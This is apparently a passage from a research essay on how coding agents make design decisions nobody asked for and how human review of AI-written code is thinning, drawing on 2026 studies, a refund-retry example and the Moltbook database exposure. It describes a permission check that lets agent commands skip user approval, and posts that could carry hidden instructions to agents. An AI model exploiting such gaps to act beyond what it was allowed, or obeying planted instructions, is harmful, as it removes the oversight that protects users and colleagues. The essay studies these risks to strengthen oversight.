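*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) compares the automation of AI research with the move from assembly language to high-level programming languages. In assembly, programmers wrote out the individual instructions for the processor. In a high-level language, they write something closer to mathematics or English, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine code. Compilers now write nearly all machine code, but programmers still decide what their programs should do, so a high share of machine-written code does not by itself show that humans have lost authority.

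Programmers kept design authority because their source code determines what the program does. The language's definition sets what each statement means, and a correct compiler can choose only among translations that preserve that meaning. The compiler still makes an enormous number of choices, such as which values to keep in the processor's fastest memory, but these mostly affect speed and size. A programmer who wants three retries instead of five can change one number, and the compiled program will retry three times.

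Two correct compilers will turn the same program into machine code that behaves the same way, because the language's definition fixes what the program means. A request to a coding agent has no such definition behind it, so two good agents given the same two sentences about retries may write different rules that both satisfy the request. Anthropic says that humans now supply the goal and "no longer need to supply the method", whereas a programmer using a compiler supplies both. In a post that Nolan quotes, Cherny explained that his team now hires mostly generalists because "the model can fill in the details", but some of those details are design decisions.

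Programmers also discover gaps differently with a coding agent than with a compiler. If a program calls a function that doesn't exist, the compiler stops and reports an error. A coding agent can ask what the programmer meant, but it can also guess, write the missing function and continue.

After compiling a program, people keep the source code, and they edit and recompile it when they want a change. But after a session with a coding agent, people keep the code it wrote, and the request may survive only as a line in the pull request. An engineer who opens the file a year later sees a retry limit of five and can't tell whether a colleague wanted five or the agent happened to pick it.

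Compilers aren't perfect translators. Chan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that compilers have bugs, though rarely. C is a more awkward case because it leaves the effect of certain programming errors undefined. Some compilers have assumed those errors never happen and so removed safety checks that programmers wrote. This exception fits the argument, because programmers lost control where their code didn't determine what the program would do.

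A coding agent can also work much like a compiler. Suppose a team has one translate an existing program into another language without changing its behaviour, and checks the result with thousands of tests. The agent makes few decisions about behaviour, although it still decides how to organise the new code, which affects how easily people can change it later. With projects like this, AI could write close to 100% of a company's code while the company kept nearly all its authority over what its software does.

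### A few lines on permissions

An AI can make a design decision while writing almost none of the code. For example, people might write all but five lines of a 50,000-line scaffold that asks the user before it runs any command. Users complain that it keeps asking about the same commands, so an engineer tells a coding agent to stop the scaffold from asking twice about the same one. The agent has to decide what counts as the same command. It might compare whole commands, or only the first word of each.

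Suppose AI wrote only 0.01% of an agent's scaffold, but that share includes the check that decides whether a command needs the user's approval, and the check compares only the first word of each command with those already approved. Once a user approves a harmless command that lists recent changes in Git, the version-control tool, every other Git command in that session runs without asking the user for approval, including the one that overwrites colleagues' work on the shared server. If the engineer reviewing the code doesn't notice the comparison, she has approved a rule about what the agent may do to other people's work and never considered the alternative.

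Short passages of code can also have very wide effects. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging flag. The version of Codex described earlier blocks any action with a risk score above 80, a threshold that takes up two characters. Permission rules are especially likely to have wide effects because they apply to every later action, whereas a thousand lines that convert dates between formats could be written in many ways without anyone caring which.

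If people had instead written only those five lines and left the other 49,995 to agents, AI's share would be 99.99%, but people would still have decided which commands need a question. The engineer in the example could have made that decision by adding a few words to her request, but only if she had noticed that "the same command" left something to decide.

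## Design decisions that coding agents make unasked

The engineer who wanted fewer permission questions didn't realise that "the same command" left a design decision open. Most requests have gaps like this, because a request that settled everything would be about as long as the program. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) claim in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* that developers hand authority to coding agents through such gaps, often without realising that the agents are making important design decisions.

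### From an open request to a fixed design

When a request leaves a choice open, a coding agent can ask about it, but Kasibatla and colleagues describe Claude Code as asking only sporadically. Otherwise it chooses a default. *Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents without explicit rules fall back on whatever was common in their training data. These defaults differ between models, so a team that switches models may change them unintentionally.

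Coding agents often make a design decision by leaving something out. *Context Before Code* (2026), an experience report on building two systems with AI, found that the generated code worked but usually lacked role checks and the rules that keep one customer's data away from another's, unless the prompt specified them. The sample is small, and the developers were reporting on their own work.

The resulting code then passes its tests. A test catches a bad choice only if its writer considered that choice, and a coding agent that writes both the code and the tests will usually test for the behaviour it picked. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites earlier research in which passing tests was weak evidence that a change respected a project's design constraints.

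Later work on a project tends to copy the design choices in its existing code. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) reports on a focus group of software architects in which one practitioner described writing the first feature or two by hand, because coding agents work better with existing code to imitate. The agents then spread that practitioner's choices through the project, whereas they would spread an agent's choices if an agent had written the first feature.

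People also copy design decisions already in the code. The program that Kasibatla and colleagues used in their experiment already limited each paper to three reviewers. One participant kept the limit, which they would normally have rejected, because "the code already has these constraints".

By then the choice exists in several places, and it has become expensive to reverse while nobody was looking at it.

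### An invented example: retrying a refund

In an invented example, a shop runs a customer-service agent that can look up orders, send messages and issue refunds through a payment company. A staff member must approve any refund above $50. Network trouble sometimes makes the agent's tools fail, so a developer asks a coding agent for "a retry when a tool call fails". The coding agent writes 25 lines of code that wrap every tool call and repeat any that fail.

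| Choice | What the coding agent did | What a reviewer can see in the change |
|---|---|---|
| How many retries, and how far apart | Three, after one, two and four seconds | The numbers |
| Which failures to retry | All of them | A line that catches every error, but no list of what counts as one |
| Whether to repeat a payment | Treated refunds like any other call | Nothing, because the code makes no exception for payments |
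| What follows a refused permission | The scaffold asks again | Nothing, because the code that reports a refusal as an error is in another file |
| What the log keeps | Only the final result | Nothing, because no line records the earlier attempts |
| What happens after the last failure | The model gets the error and picks the next step | A line that returns the error, but not what the model will do with it |

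The decision in the third row is the one that loses money. When a refund call times out, the scaffold can't distinguish between a request that never arrived and a refund that was paid but whose confirmation got lost. In the second case, a retry pays the customer again. The usual protection is to attach a unique label to each refund so that the payment company recognises a repeat and doesn't pay twice, but the coding agent's code doesn't do this. If the shop issues 10,000 refunds a month at an average of $40, 1% of the calls time out, and half of those had already gone through, about 50 customers a month are refunded twice, which costs the shop about $2,000.

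The permission rule fails because the existing scaffold reports a staff member's refusal to the model as a failed tool call, which the new code retries. A staff member who declines a $400 refund sees the same request up to three more times, and approving it once releases the money.

The tests pass anyway, including one the coding agent wrote in which a stand-in tool fails twice and then works. It checks that the result arrives on the third attempt, but it can't reveal a double payment because the stand-in never pays anyone before it fails. The pull request has an accurate description: the agent now retries failed tool calls up to three times.

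A reviewer might question whether three retries is too many, because that number appears in the code. To find the payment problem, she would have to ask what happens if the first refund went through, which nothing in the code suggests. An engineer who has worked on payments would probably ask this immediately. Someone who hasn't could understand all 25 lines without being able to name the alternative, so she would lack the knowledge that design authority requires.

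Over the next few months, the shop adds tools that issue store credit, cancel orders and book couriers. Each time, the coding agent reuses the existing retry code. Then an accountant notices that some customers were refunded twice. Preventing double refunds takes an afternoon, but the team must also work out which of the other tools are safe to retry. They also have to change the log to record every attempt, which means rewriting the finance department's monthly report, because it counts each log entry as one refund.

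A good coding agent might have attached the label without being told, because doing so is common practice in payment software. The shop would have kept its $2,000 a month, and few people would have complained. But the developer still wouldn't have decided whether the shop's agent may repeat a payment, and wouldn't know to check for the label if a different model later wrote the code.

### Architecture chosen through a prompt

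Konrad and colleagues apply a similar argument to software architecture, the large-scale structure of a program. In a position paper based on a survey of six coding tools, they identify five ways that agents make architectural decisions. Two of these are the choice of model and the defaults used where rules are missing. Agents also shape a program's structure when they divide a job among sub-agents, since each sub-agent tends to produce its own part of the code. Templates bring in a framework, a database and a login system that the template's author chose. A coding tool may also determine how the program connects to outside services.

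They illustrated the argument by having Claude Code, on its default settings, build three versions of a customer-service chatbot. The first prompt asked for a chatbot that answered questions from an FAQ, and Claude Code produced 141 lines in two files. The second asked for answers in a fixed format and a check that they fit it. Claude Code produced 472 lines, including a retry handler that waited longer after each failure and a fallback answer if the retries ran out. The third gave the chatbot three tools, one of which passed the customer to a human. That version had 827 lines, with a database and a ten-round control loop.

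None of the three prompts, as the paper gives them, mentions retries, a fallback or the number of rounds. The number of rounds is a design decision about an agent system because it affects how long the chatbot keeps trying before it stops. The coding agent chose ten, which may be a good number.

The paper's stronger conclusion, that wording alone produced different systems for the same task, goes further than this evidence. A chatbot with three tools has more to do than one that reads from a list, so much of the extra code was needed to meet the third prompt's requirements. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts already contained architectural expectations, and that they ran each one once, with one tool and one model. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026), a follow-up from October, compared two architectures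 to measure the effect of wording. It found that prompting altered only one of them, while an AI reviewer altered both, so the effect of wording depends on the design.

Their claim that almost no one reviews these decisions is also an inference, because they didn't observe any reviews. They reason that an agent makes many choices in a single step, takes seconds over what a team might discuss for days, and leaves no record of its reasons. This makes careful review unlikely, but some developers do take care. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports a survey in which 23 respondents considered agents unsuitable for high-level planning and 13 considered them suitable. One respondent refused to use them for system design, and another warned that agents' architectural decisions "can come to bite back".

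These developers keep control of the decisions they recognise as architecture. Few people would call a retry handler architecture, so a developer who would never let an agent pick the database might let it decide whether to repeat a payment.

### Asking before the code exists

Kasibatla and colleagues built a programming assistant, Aporia, to bring such decisions to the programmer's attention. The programmer types a goal, and Aporia asks yes-or-no questions, five at a time, about how the feature should behave. Each question comes with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code. The answers go into a "Decision Bank", a list that the programmer can edit at any time, including by adding decisions Aporia never asked about. Aporia writes a set of tests for each decision and runs them when it later writes the feature.

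For the refund agent, a useful question would be "Should the agent repeat a refund if it doesn't know whether the first one went through?" A developer who had never thought about it could probably answer in a few seconds, especially if she could read the arguments. Her answer would then stay in the Decision Bank, where a colleague could find it.

The researchers tested Aporia on 14 programmers, six of them professional engineers and the rest students. Each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code, which used the same underlying model. Both tasks added a feature to a small web application for managing academic conferences. One was to control who could see a paper's details, and the other was to help organisers pick reviewers. Both were deliberately open-ended. The study covered ordinary software, but access control is also one of the main things people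 have to decide when they design an agent.

Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code. That figure warrants some caution because the researchers counted every answered question as a decision, which favors a tool that asks more questions, and they had to judge what counted as a decision in the Claude Code chats. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes", much like the engineer who picks "optimistic" retries without knowing what the word means.

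The better evidence is what participants believed about their own programs. After each task, they described the rules they thought they had implemented, without access to the code, and the researchers compared these descriptions with what the code did. With Claude Code, 12.1% of the described rules were wrong, compared with 4.7% with Aporia. Each person described ten or eleven rules, so they held a little over one false belief per person with Claude Code and about one for every two people with Aporia.

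One participant wrote that unrelated users "can see nothing", but any of them could open the paper's PDF because the code had no access check on that part of the site. Like the shop's double refund, the flaw was an omission, and it didn't show up when the participant used the program normally.

The study gives only indirect support for the claim that people cede decisions without noticing. Nine of the 14 participants said that Aporia had raised matters they hadn't thought of, and one estimated that they would have missed at least five decisions without its questions. With Claude Code, seven voiced doubts about their design when they had to describe it, and some had not reflected on it before then. One said, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan."

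But the measure closest to an unasked decision showed no clear improvement. The researchers counted rules that were in the code but missing from the participant's description, such as listing reviewers alphabetically when the participant never mentioned an order. They found an average of 2.57 such rules with Claude Code and 1.71 with Aporia, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a group this small. Some participants may also have known about a rule and not bothered to write it down.

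Aporia can only help with decisions it asks about. One instance of Claude Code writes its questions and another writes its programs, so the second may miss the same possibilities as the first. Kasibatla and colleagues call this an open problem. Their method also requires decisions that a test can check. They don't recommend it for small, well-defined jobs such as fixing bugs, and a request to "add a retry" looks like one of those jobs.

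### The missing rule at Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that went viral in January 2026. Its founder wrote on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it, and that AI turned his vision for the technical architecture into reality. Late that month, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change the whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* traces this to a single missing setting.

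Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a database host. A website built this way sends a key to every visitor's browser. This is normally safe because the key only identifies the project, while database rules called row-level security decide which records each visitor may see or change. Moltbook's database lacked those rules, so any visitor could use the key to see and change every record.

The database held 1.5 million tokens that would let an intruder take over agents' accounts, 35,000 email addresses and about 4,000 private conversations between agents, some of which contained passwords for other services. Wiz showed that an outsider could also edit posts. This mattered more than on an ordinary social network because thousands of agents read the posts and might follow instructions hidden in them. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently, and 404 Media's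 *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported it. Wiz describes what an attacker could have done rather than an actual theft.

A reviewer would have had trouble finding the fault by reading the website's code, because the line that contains the key is the same in a safe project and an exposed one. The site also worked, perhaps more easily because of the fault. Supabase's guide *Row Level Security* explains that once a developer turns the protection on, visitors can't reach any data through the public key until someone writes rules that let them. So a coding agent that forgets the protection gets a working page straight away, while one that turns it on but forgets the rules gets an empty page.

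Wiz's report confirms the cause, but it doesn't establish how the setting came to be missing. The founder had the right to decide and the ability to change the setting, but he most likely didn't know he had a choice, since it is hard to believe he wanted strangers to control his users' agents. The coding tool may instead have warned him, and he may have dismissed the warning.

One part of the usual mechanism is missing here, because the decision was still easy to reverse. Moltbook's team closed the last gap about three hours after Wiz reported the first one, although it took four rounds of fixes. The first round stopped outsiders from reading some of the data but still let them edit posts, and later rounds covered parts of the database that Wiz had not noticed at first. The team could not undo the exposure itself, because any email address somebody had already copied was no longer private.

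### Defaults before coding agents

Programmers have always relied on choices that other people made. Someone who installs a retry library accepts the number of attempts it sets, and junior engineers make hundreds of small decisions that their managers never hear about. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for replacing human inspection with coding agents, says that human reviewers mostly comment on surface defects and style rather than architecture. If so, many design decisions went unexamined long before coding agents began making them.

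Moltbook is partly a case of this older problem. According to Supabase's guide, new tables in the standard part of the database on existing projects grant every privilege to everyone by default, including visitors who haven't signed in. People at Supabase chose that default, and a human programmer in a hurry could have left it in place too.

Unexamined defaults are nothing new, and a coding agent may well pick better ones than a tired junior engineer. The most obvious change is how many there are. A junior engineer who writes one retry rule in an afternoon has time to consider how it affects refunds and to ask a colleague. An engineer who merges several times as much code as before accepts many more such choices, and the coding agent doesn't necessarily point them out.

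Coding agents also make the same choices across many projects. Konrad and colleagues note that three popular tools for generating web applications, Bolt.new, Lovable and v0, default to the same combination of programming language and components. This makes it easier for developers to move between projects, but a flaw in any of those components affects many projects.

A library's defaults are just as widespread, but its makers can document them and announce when they change. Supabase's *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026) announces a change to the default that affected Moltbook. Since 30 May, Supabase has been gradually changing new projects so that new tables can't be reached through its automatic interface until a developer grants access. The change is due to apply to new tables in existing projects from 30 October, while existing tables keep their settings.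 A developer can read the notice and disagree with it. A coding agent's habit of retrying every kind of failure comes with no such notice, and the agent's developer may not know about it. If a new model no longer does this, the retry code that earlier models wrote stays in place.

It is also harder to find out why an agent made a choice. If a junior engineer had written the refund code, he might say a month later that he copied it from the search tool and never thought about payments. The team would then know that nobody chose to repeat refunds and that it can change the rule without spoiling someone's plan. Ghimire and Damian point out that a coding agent starts each session with no memory of the project. If the team asks the agent in a new session why the code retries refunds, it can read the code and give a sensible reason, but that reason may have had nothing to do with the original choice.

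The record of the original session may help if the team kept it. Konrad and colleagues suggest extracting the reasons for architectural choices from the text that agents produce while they work, and storing them with the project. That would recover some choices, but if payments never came up in the agent's reasoning, there would be nothing about them to extract.

People often fail to record their reasons too. Ghimire and Damian cite a census of popular projects in which 74% of the instructions written for coding agents gave no reason. But a junior engineer who learns about the double refunds will probably remember them on his next project, whereas a coding agent will start that project without the lesson unless somebody has written it down.

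## Whether human code review is still substantive

When a coding agent makes a design decision that nobody asked for, the pull request reviewer is usually the last person who can change it before the merge. If reviewers catch such decisions, a team can leave many design choices out of its requests and still control its design. Several studies from 2026 measured how people review AI-written code, though mostly in ordinary software rather than agent systems.

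### What a comment can show

Review is substantive when the reviewer understands a change well enough to reject or alter it on its merits, even if she approves it. For example, she might read a shop's retry code, check whether a repeated refund could pay a customer twice, and approve the change after concluding that it can't. Someone who rubber-stamps the same change would have approved it even if it could pay customers twice.

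A reviewer who understood the code and one who didn't may both leave an approval with no text. Researchers can't observe what a reviewer understood, so they look for evidence of it, most often a written comment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) counts a review as substantive if it includes a comment written by a human, and calls the others silent approvals.

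Counting human comments can overstate or understate how substantive a review was. A reviewer may ask for a clearer variable name without considering whether the code could pay a refund twice. Another may raise that problem with a colleague in person before the colleague opens the pull request, and then leave no comment. Many small changes need no comment. A reviewer can also post AI-drafted comments under her own name, and a researcher would probably count them as human.

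The number of comments human reviewers write is a flawed measure of how well they understand the code. It can still show a trend if its flaws stay the same over time, but they may have changed. Automated reviewers now point out missing tests and misspelt names before a person looks, so a human reviewer may have fewer small problems to comment on. She could comment less often while understanding the code as well as before.

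### Review before coding agents

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird, which found that reviewers struggled most with understanding the changes they reviewed. A reviewer sees the changed lines, but the effects of a change often depend on other code. In the refund example, the code that reported a staff member's refusal as an error was in another file.

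*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research that found brief discussions, few reviewers and rapid approvals, even for code that people wrote. Before AI wrote most of the code at the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of its pull requests got a human approval without a comment, and another 11% got no human review. Reviewers commented on about 39%.

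Those figures start in 2024, when programmers already had autocomplete and chatbots, so they have no pre-AI baseline. Even so, most changes at this company went through without a written reviewer comment well before agents produced changes in bulk.

Even light review had some value. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 2014 study of three open-source projects in which participation in reviews predicted the number of defects after release. But that is evidence about bugs, and critics of human review say that such review seldom reached architecture in the first place, as the previous section noted.

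### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces or recommends instead of checking it against other evidence. People may act on the system's bad advice or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Human reviewers are exposed to this bias twice, because an agent wrote the change and an AI reviewer has often already approved it.

An AI-written pull request may make a reviewer less careful. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* that it can have plausible code, a polished description and generated tests, yet leave the reviewer unsure about edge cases and who will maintain the code. When people wrote the descriptions and tests, these were some evidence that the author had thought about the change, but an agent produces them whether or not anyone has.

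The bias can be hard to notice because the results may improve. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reviewer working alone spots 30% of the choices her team would reject, and an AI reviewer flags 40%, independently of which ones she would spot. If she keeps reading as carefully as before, together they catch 58%. If she starts checking only what the AI reviewer flags, they catch 40%. That is still more than the 30% she caught alone, even though she no longer finds any of the problems herself.

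Heavy workloads make this more likely. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks and pay less attention to repeated warnings.

According to Bodkin and colleagues, 1996 experiments by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues showed that people who see themselves as accountable for a decision check more and show less automation bias. This is one reason Bodkin and colleagues expect their proposed audits, in which staff explain their work to outsiders, to change how people review.

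However, the finding is about how accountable people feel, and a company can put a reviewer's name on every merge without making her feel accountable. Even a reviewer who does feel accountable may not have time to check the code. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 46% worried about being held responsible for code that they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. Half agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they didn't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

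### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a company that sells customer-support software to other businesses told its several hundred engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The officer measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month, and the company put no limit on spending for AI coding tools. The company gave the researchers, He and colleagues, records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

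To estimate AI's effect on output, the researchers compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they began using AI. They then compared that change with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Developers started at different times, so events that affected everyone, such as the target itself, largely cancel out. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In the researchers' preferred model, AI use accounts for about a 1.46-fold increase, and the rest reflects changes across the whole company.

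The comparison between developers supports conclusions about output, but not about review. The study has no similar company to compare this one's review history with, so He and colleagues describe how review changed without estimating how much of the change AI caused.

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing rose to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

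These percentages are misleading about what reviewers did because the total grew so much. The table below converts them to counts, scaled so that early 2025 has 100 pull requests. The counts are approximate because He and colleagues round their percentages and the starting months may not match exactly.

| What a human did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a comment | 39 | 65 |
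| Approved silently | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before. There were also about 50% more reviewers, so each commented on roughly as many as before, on average. This fits He and colleagues' finding that the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed increased about ninefold.

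In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal with too many subordinates has to divide her attention among them and similarly endorses proposals she hasn't studied. But late in the period, this company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so those changes no longer reached a human reviewer.

The company kept up by putting a smaller share of its work through careful review, which did not get faster. Among pull requests with a commented human review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, at least 114 hours at the peak, and still at least about 73 hours in 2026.

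### Signs that quality held up

The company's other records look better. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because something went wrong, fell slightly. It should have risen if reviewers had been letting through many more faults. He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. In the week after merging an AI-written change, authors opened a bug fix in the same project somewhat more often than after other changes. But they also opened new features more often, by nearly the same margin, so they seem to have been busier in general.

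These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They are weaker evidence against a slow one, because reverts and quick fixes miss faults that take months to appear and code that works but is hard to maintain. The company's output also grew so fast that new pull requests could dilute the share of reverts.

Revert rates show even less about design authority. People revert a change when they notice harm. If a coding agent decides that the scaffold keeps only the final result of each retry in its log, nothing breaks and nobody reverts it, even if everyone on the team would have preferred a full record. A company could therefore have very few reverts even when very few people know why its software behaves as it does.

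### Do reviewers treat AI-written code differently?

By April 2026, about 90% of one company's pull requests were labelled as AI-written. Compared with unlabelled pull requests by the same author in the same month, and allowing for size, labelled ones were just as likely to get a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

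This fits with the company-wide fall in review if review became rarer for all code. In that case, an engineer whose AI-written changes often went unreviewed in April 2026 could expect much the same for the few she wrote by hand. Reviewers had more code than they could review, and nearly all of it was AI-written. They don't seem to have skipped reviewing it because an AI wrote it.

The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers couldn't observe how the company attached the label, and engineers may give AI safer work, or work that is harder to explain. By the end of the period, few unlabelled changes were left to compare.

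Duma and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests written by coding agents in open-source GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% had any visible review by a human, alone or alongside an AI.

Those figures may be less alarming than they look. Many projects review little of anything, and a developer who asks an agent for a change, reads the result and merges it herself may leave no record of a review. Duma and colleagues also counted unmerged changes, so some of the unreviewed ones may be proposals nobody took up. A fairer comparison uses only projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests.

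| Share of pull requests with | Written by agents | Written by humans |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| At least one human reviewer | 30% | 31% |
| Human reviewers only | 6% | 17% |
| AI reviewers only | 41% | 35% |

In these projects, agent-written changes got a recorded review slightly more often than human-written ones, and a human took part about equally often. The big difference, shown in the third row, is that when a person reviewed an agent's change, an AI reviewer had usually reviewed it too. Automation bias could matter in that situation.

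The content of human comments also differed. On agent-written changes, 26% were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Duma and colleagues count these instructions separately from human review, which can mislead when the question is who holds design authority. An engineer who tells the agent to exempt refunds from retries has made a design decision, yet the human review category excludes that comment and includes "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

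Excluding steering and other automation commands, Duma et al. found about 43 human comments per hundred agent-written pull requests and 74 per hundred human-written ones. He et al. found slightly more comments on AI-written changes than on human-written ones. The studies aren't directly comparable because Duma et al. didn't control for author, month and size. A maintainer may also write less to an agent than to a volunteer she hopes to keep.

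Studies also disagree about the number of review rounds. A round begins when a reviewer asks for changes and ends when she looks at the revised version. Zhong and others studied 278,790 review conversations and found, according to Rahman and colleagues, that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference at their company.

An extra round of review is some of the best evidence in these records that a reviewer affected a change, but it may also mean that the agent misunderstood her the first time. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that reviewers often had to supply what the author of an AI-written change had left out, such as the reasons for it or proof that it worked. Respondents didn't reject AI-written changes on principle, but they wanted a limited scope, a rationale that fits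 the project, testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. A reviewer who has to ask for all of that may go through several rounds before she gets to the design.

### Open-source AI projects

The evidence closest to agent systems comes from Bodkin and colleagues, who analysed 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations with AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods found no trace of coding agents, with the nine months to June 2026. The sample covers many kinds of AI software, and the researchers don't report agent systems separately. It appears to include some, since the automated accounts they filtered out include ones named after OpenHands and Qwen Code, both coding agents.

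Researchers found signs of AI in 17% of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026. The true share must be higher, because some tools leave no trace by default and the way some projects merge code erases the traces of others. The group described as having no detected AI use therefore also contains some AI-written code.

In early 2024, human reviewers wrote about four inline comments per thousand lines of code reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 46% of that level for changes without detected AI use and to 36% for changes with it. Both drops are too large to attribute to chance.

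A rate per line can fall because reviewers write less or because there are more lines. These two causes can be separated using Bodkin and colleagues' monthly figures.

| Pull requests that a human reviewed | Lines each | Comments each |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 366 | 1.45 |
| June 2026, no AI detected | 603 | 1.10 |
| June 2026, AI detected | 772 | 1.11 |

The average reviewed pull request drew about a quarter fewer comments than in early 2024, and the number was about the same with or without signs of AI use. Comments per line also fell, mostly because pull requests grew; those with detected AI use more than doubled in size. The significance of this depends on what the extra lines contain, and some are in files that other software generated. But if the extra lines contain design decisions in the usual proportion, reviewers made far fewer comments per decision.

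Human review remained common. The share of changes with at least one human review stayed close to 80% for those without detected AI use. It was usually lower for those with AI use, at 71% in June 2026. The gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of core contributors instead of their number of pull requests, which gives 78% for both groups. The gap is probably due to a few repositories with many AI-written changes and relatively few contributors.

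Human review was much rarer for 42 accounts that Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, each of which had at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter. Humans reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the reviewed share fell less, to about 44%. The accounts' share of all merged changes grew from under 5% to about 15%.

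The share of merged pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026. Almost all of the decline comes from a few dozen very busy accounts, and without their changes the share stayed at 77%. Bodkin and colleagues define these accounts by volume alone and don't claim that AI wrote their code, but no person could write 300 substantial changes by hand in three months.

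The companies that build the most capable agents don't publish comparable figures. Bodkin and colleagues quote a statement on AI risk by Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". His pseudonymous colleague "roon" suggested that people at OpenAI had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. In July 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic placed his company at a stage where automatic reviews check the work and people step in by exception. These are a few people's accounts, and Selsam was arguing that the trend is dangerous. Still, they suggest that people may read more of the code in projects with public review than at companies that review privately.

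### Decisions that never reach review

Code review can catch only what is in the code. A coding agent may also ask to run commands, install packages or change settings on a live system, and some of those actions determine part of the design. If an agent runs a command that changes a database setting like Moltbook's, the developer who approves the command may be the only person with a chance to object.

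Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The types included changes to production and database configurations, and commands that could destroy data. 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

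About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who inspected the changed lines, however, approved four of the most sensitive types of action less freely.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people review more closely. Of those who had heard of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to check because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The 65 respondents working on systems where a failure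 could cause physical, medical or operational harm also approved six of the seven types without close review more often than the rest.

Approving an action quickly can be reasonable, as when a developer has already approved the same harmless command fifty times. And 57% of respondents watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, so some may have moved their attention from the permission requests to the work itself. But only 20% kept or checked a log of what their agents did, so most would have trouble finding out later which settings an agent had changed.

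In the survey, 69% of respondents said that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agent-written code, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. These answers agree with the repository data, but they are self-reports from volunteers. The researchers also had to discard about two thirds of the 583 submissions, including incomplete ones, duplicates and many filled in implausibly fast.

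### More code for each reviewer

The decline in human attention is clearest relative to the amount of code. Reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied commented on a smaller share of changes, and those in the projects Bodkin and colleagues studied wrote fewer comments per line. There is much less evidence that reviewers give AI-written changes less attention than other changes they receive at the same time. In all three repository studies, humans were about as likely to review AI-written changes as other changes once the researchers compared similar changes.

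The total amount of human reviewing has probably grown. Besides the two-thirds increase at He and colleagues' company, human reviewers in the AI projects wrote about twice as many line comments a month in June 2026 as in early 2024, excluding the fleet accounts. But they were reviewing nearly five times as many lines. Some of that growth comes from projects that were new or much less active in 2024. Engineers are doing at least as much review as before, so telling them to take it more seriously would miss much of the problem.

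At the company, the share of changes without human review rose from 11% to 32%, while ordinary contributors' changes in the open-source AI projects got human review as often as in early 2024. One likely reason for the difference is the company's target, which rewarded merged pull requests. Another is that detectable AI use was about 90% at the company but only 17% in the AI projects. Open-source maintainers also often review work from strangers, which gives them more reason to check it. If volume is the main cause of the company's decline in review, review in the open-source projects may also fall as agents write more of their code, but the evidence so far doesn't settle this.

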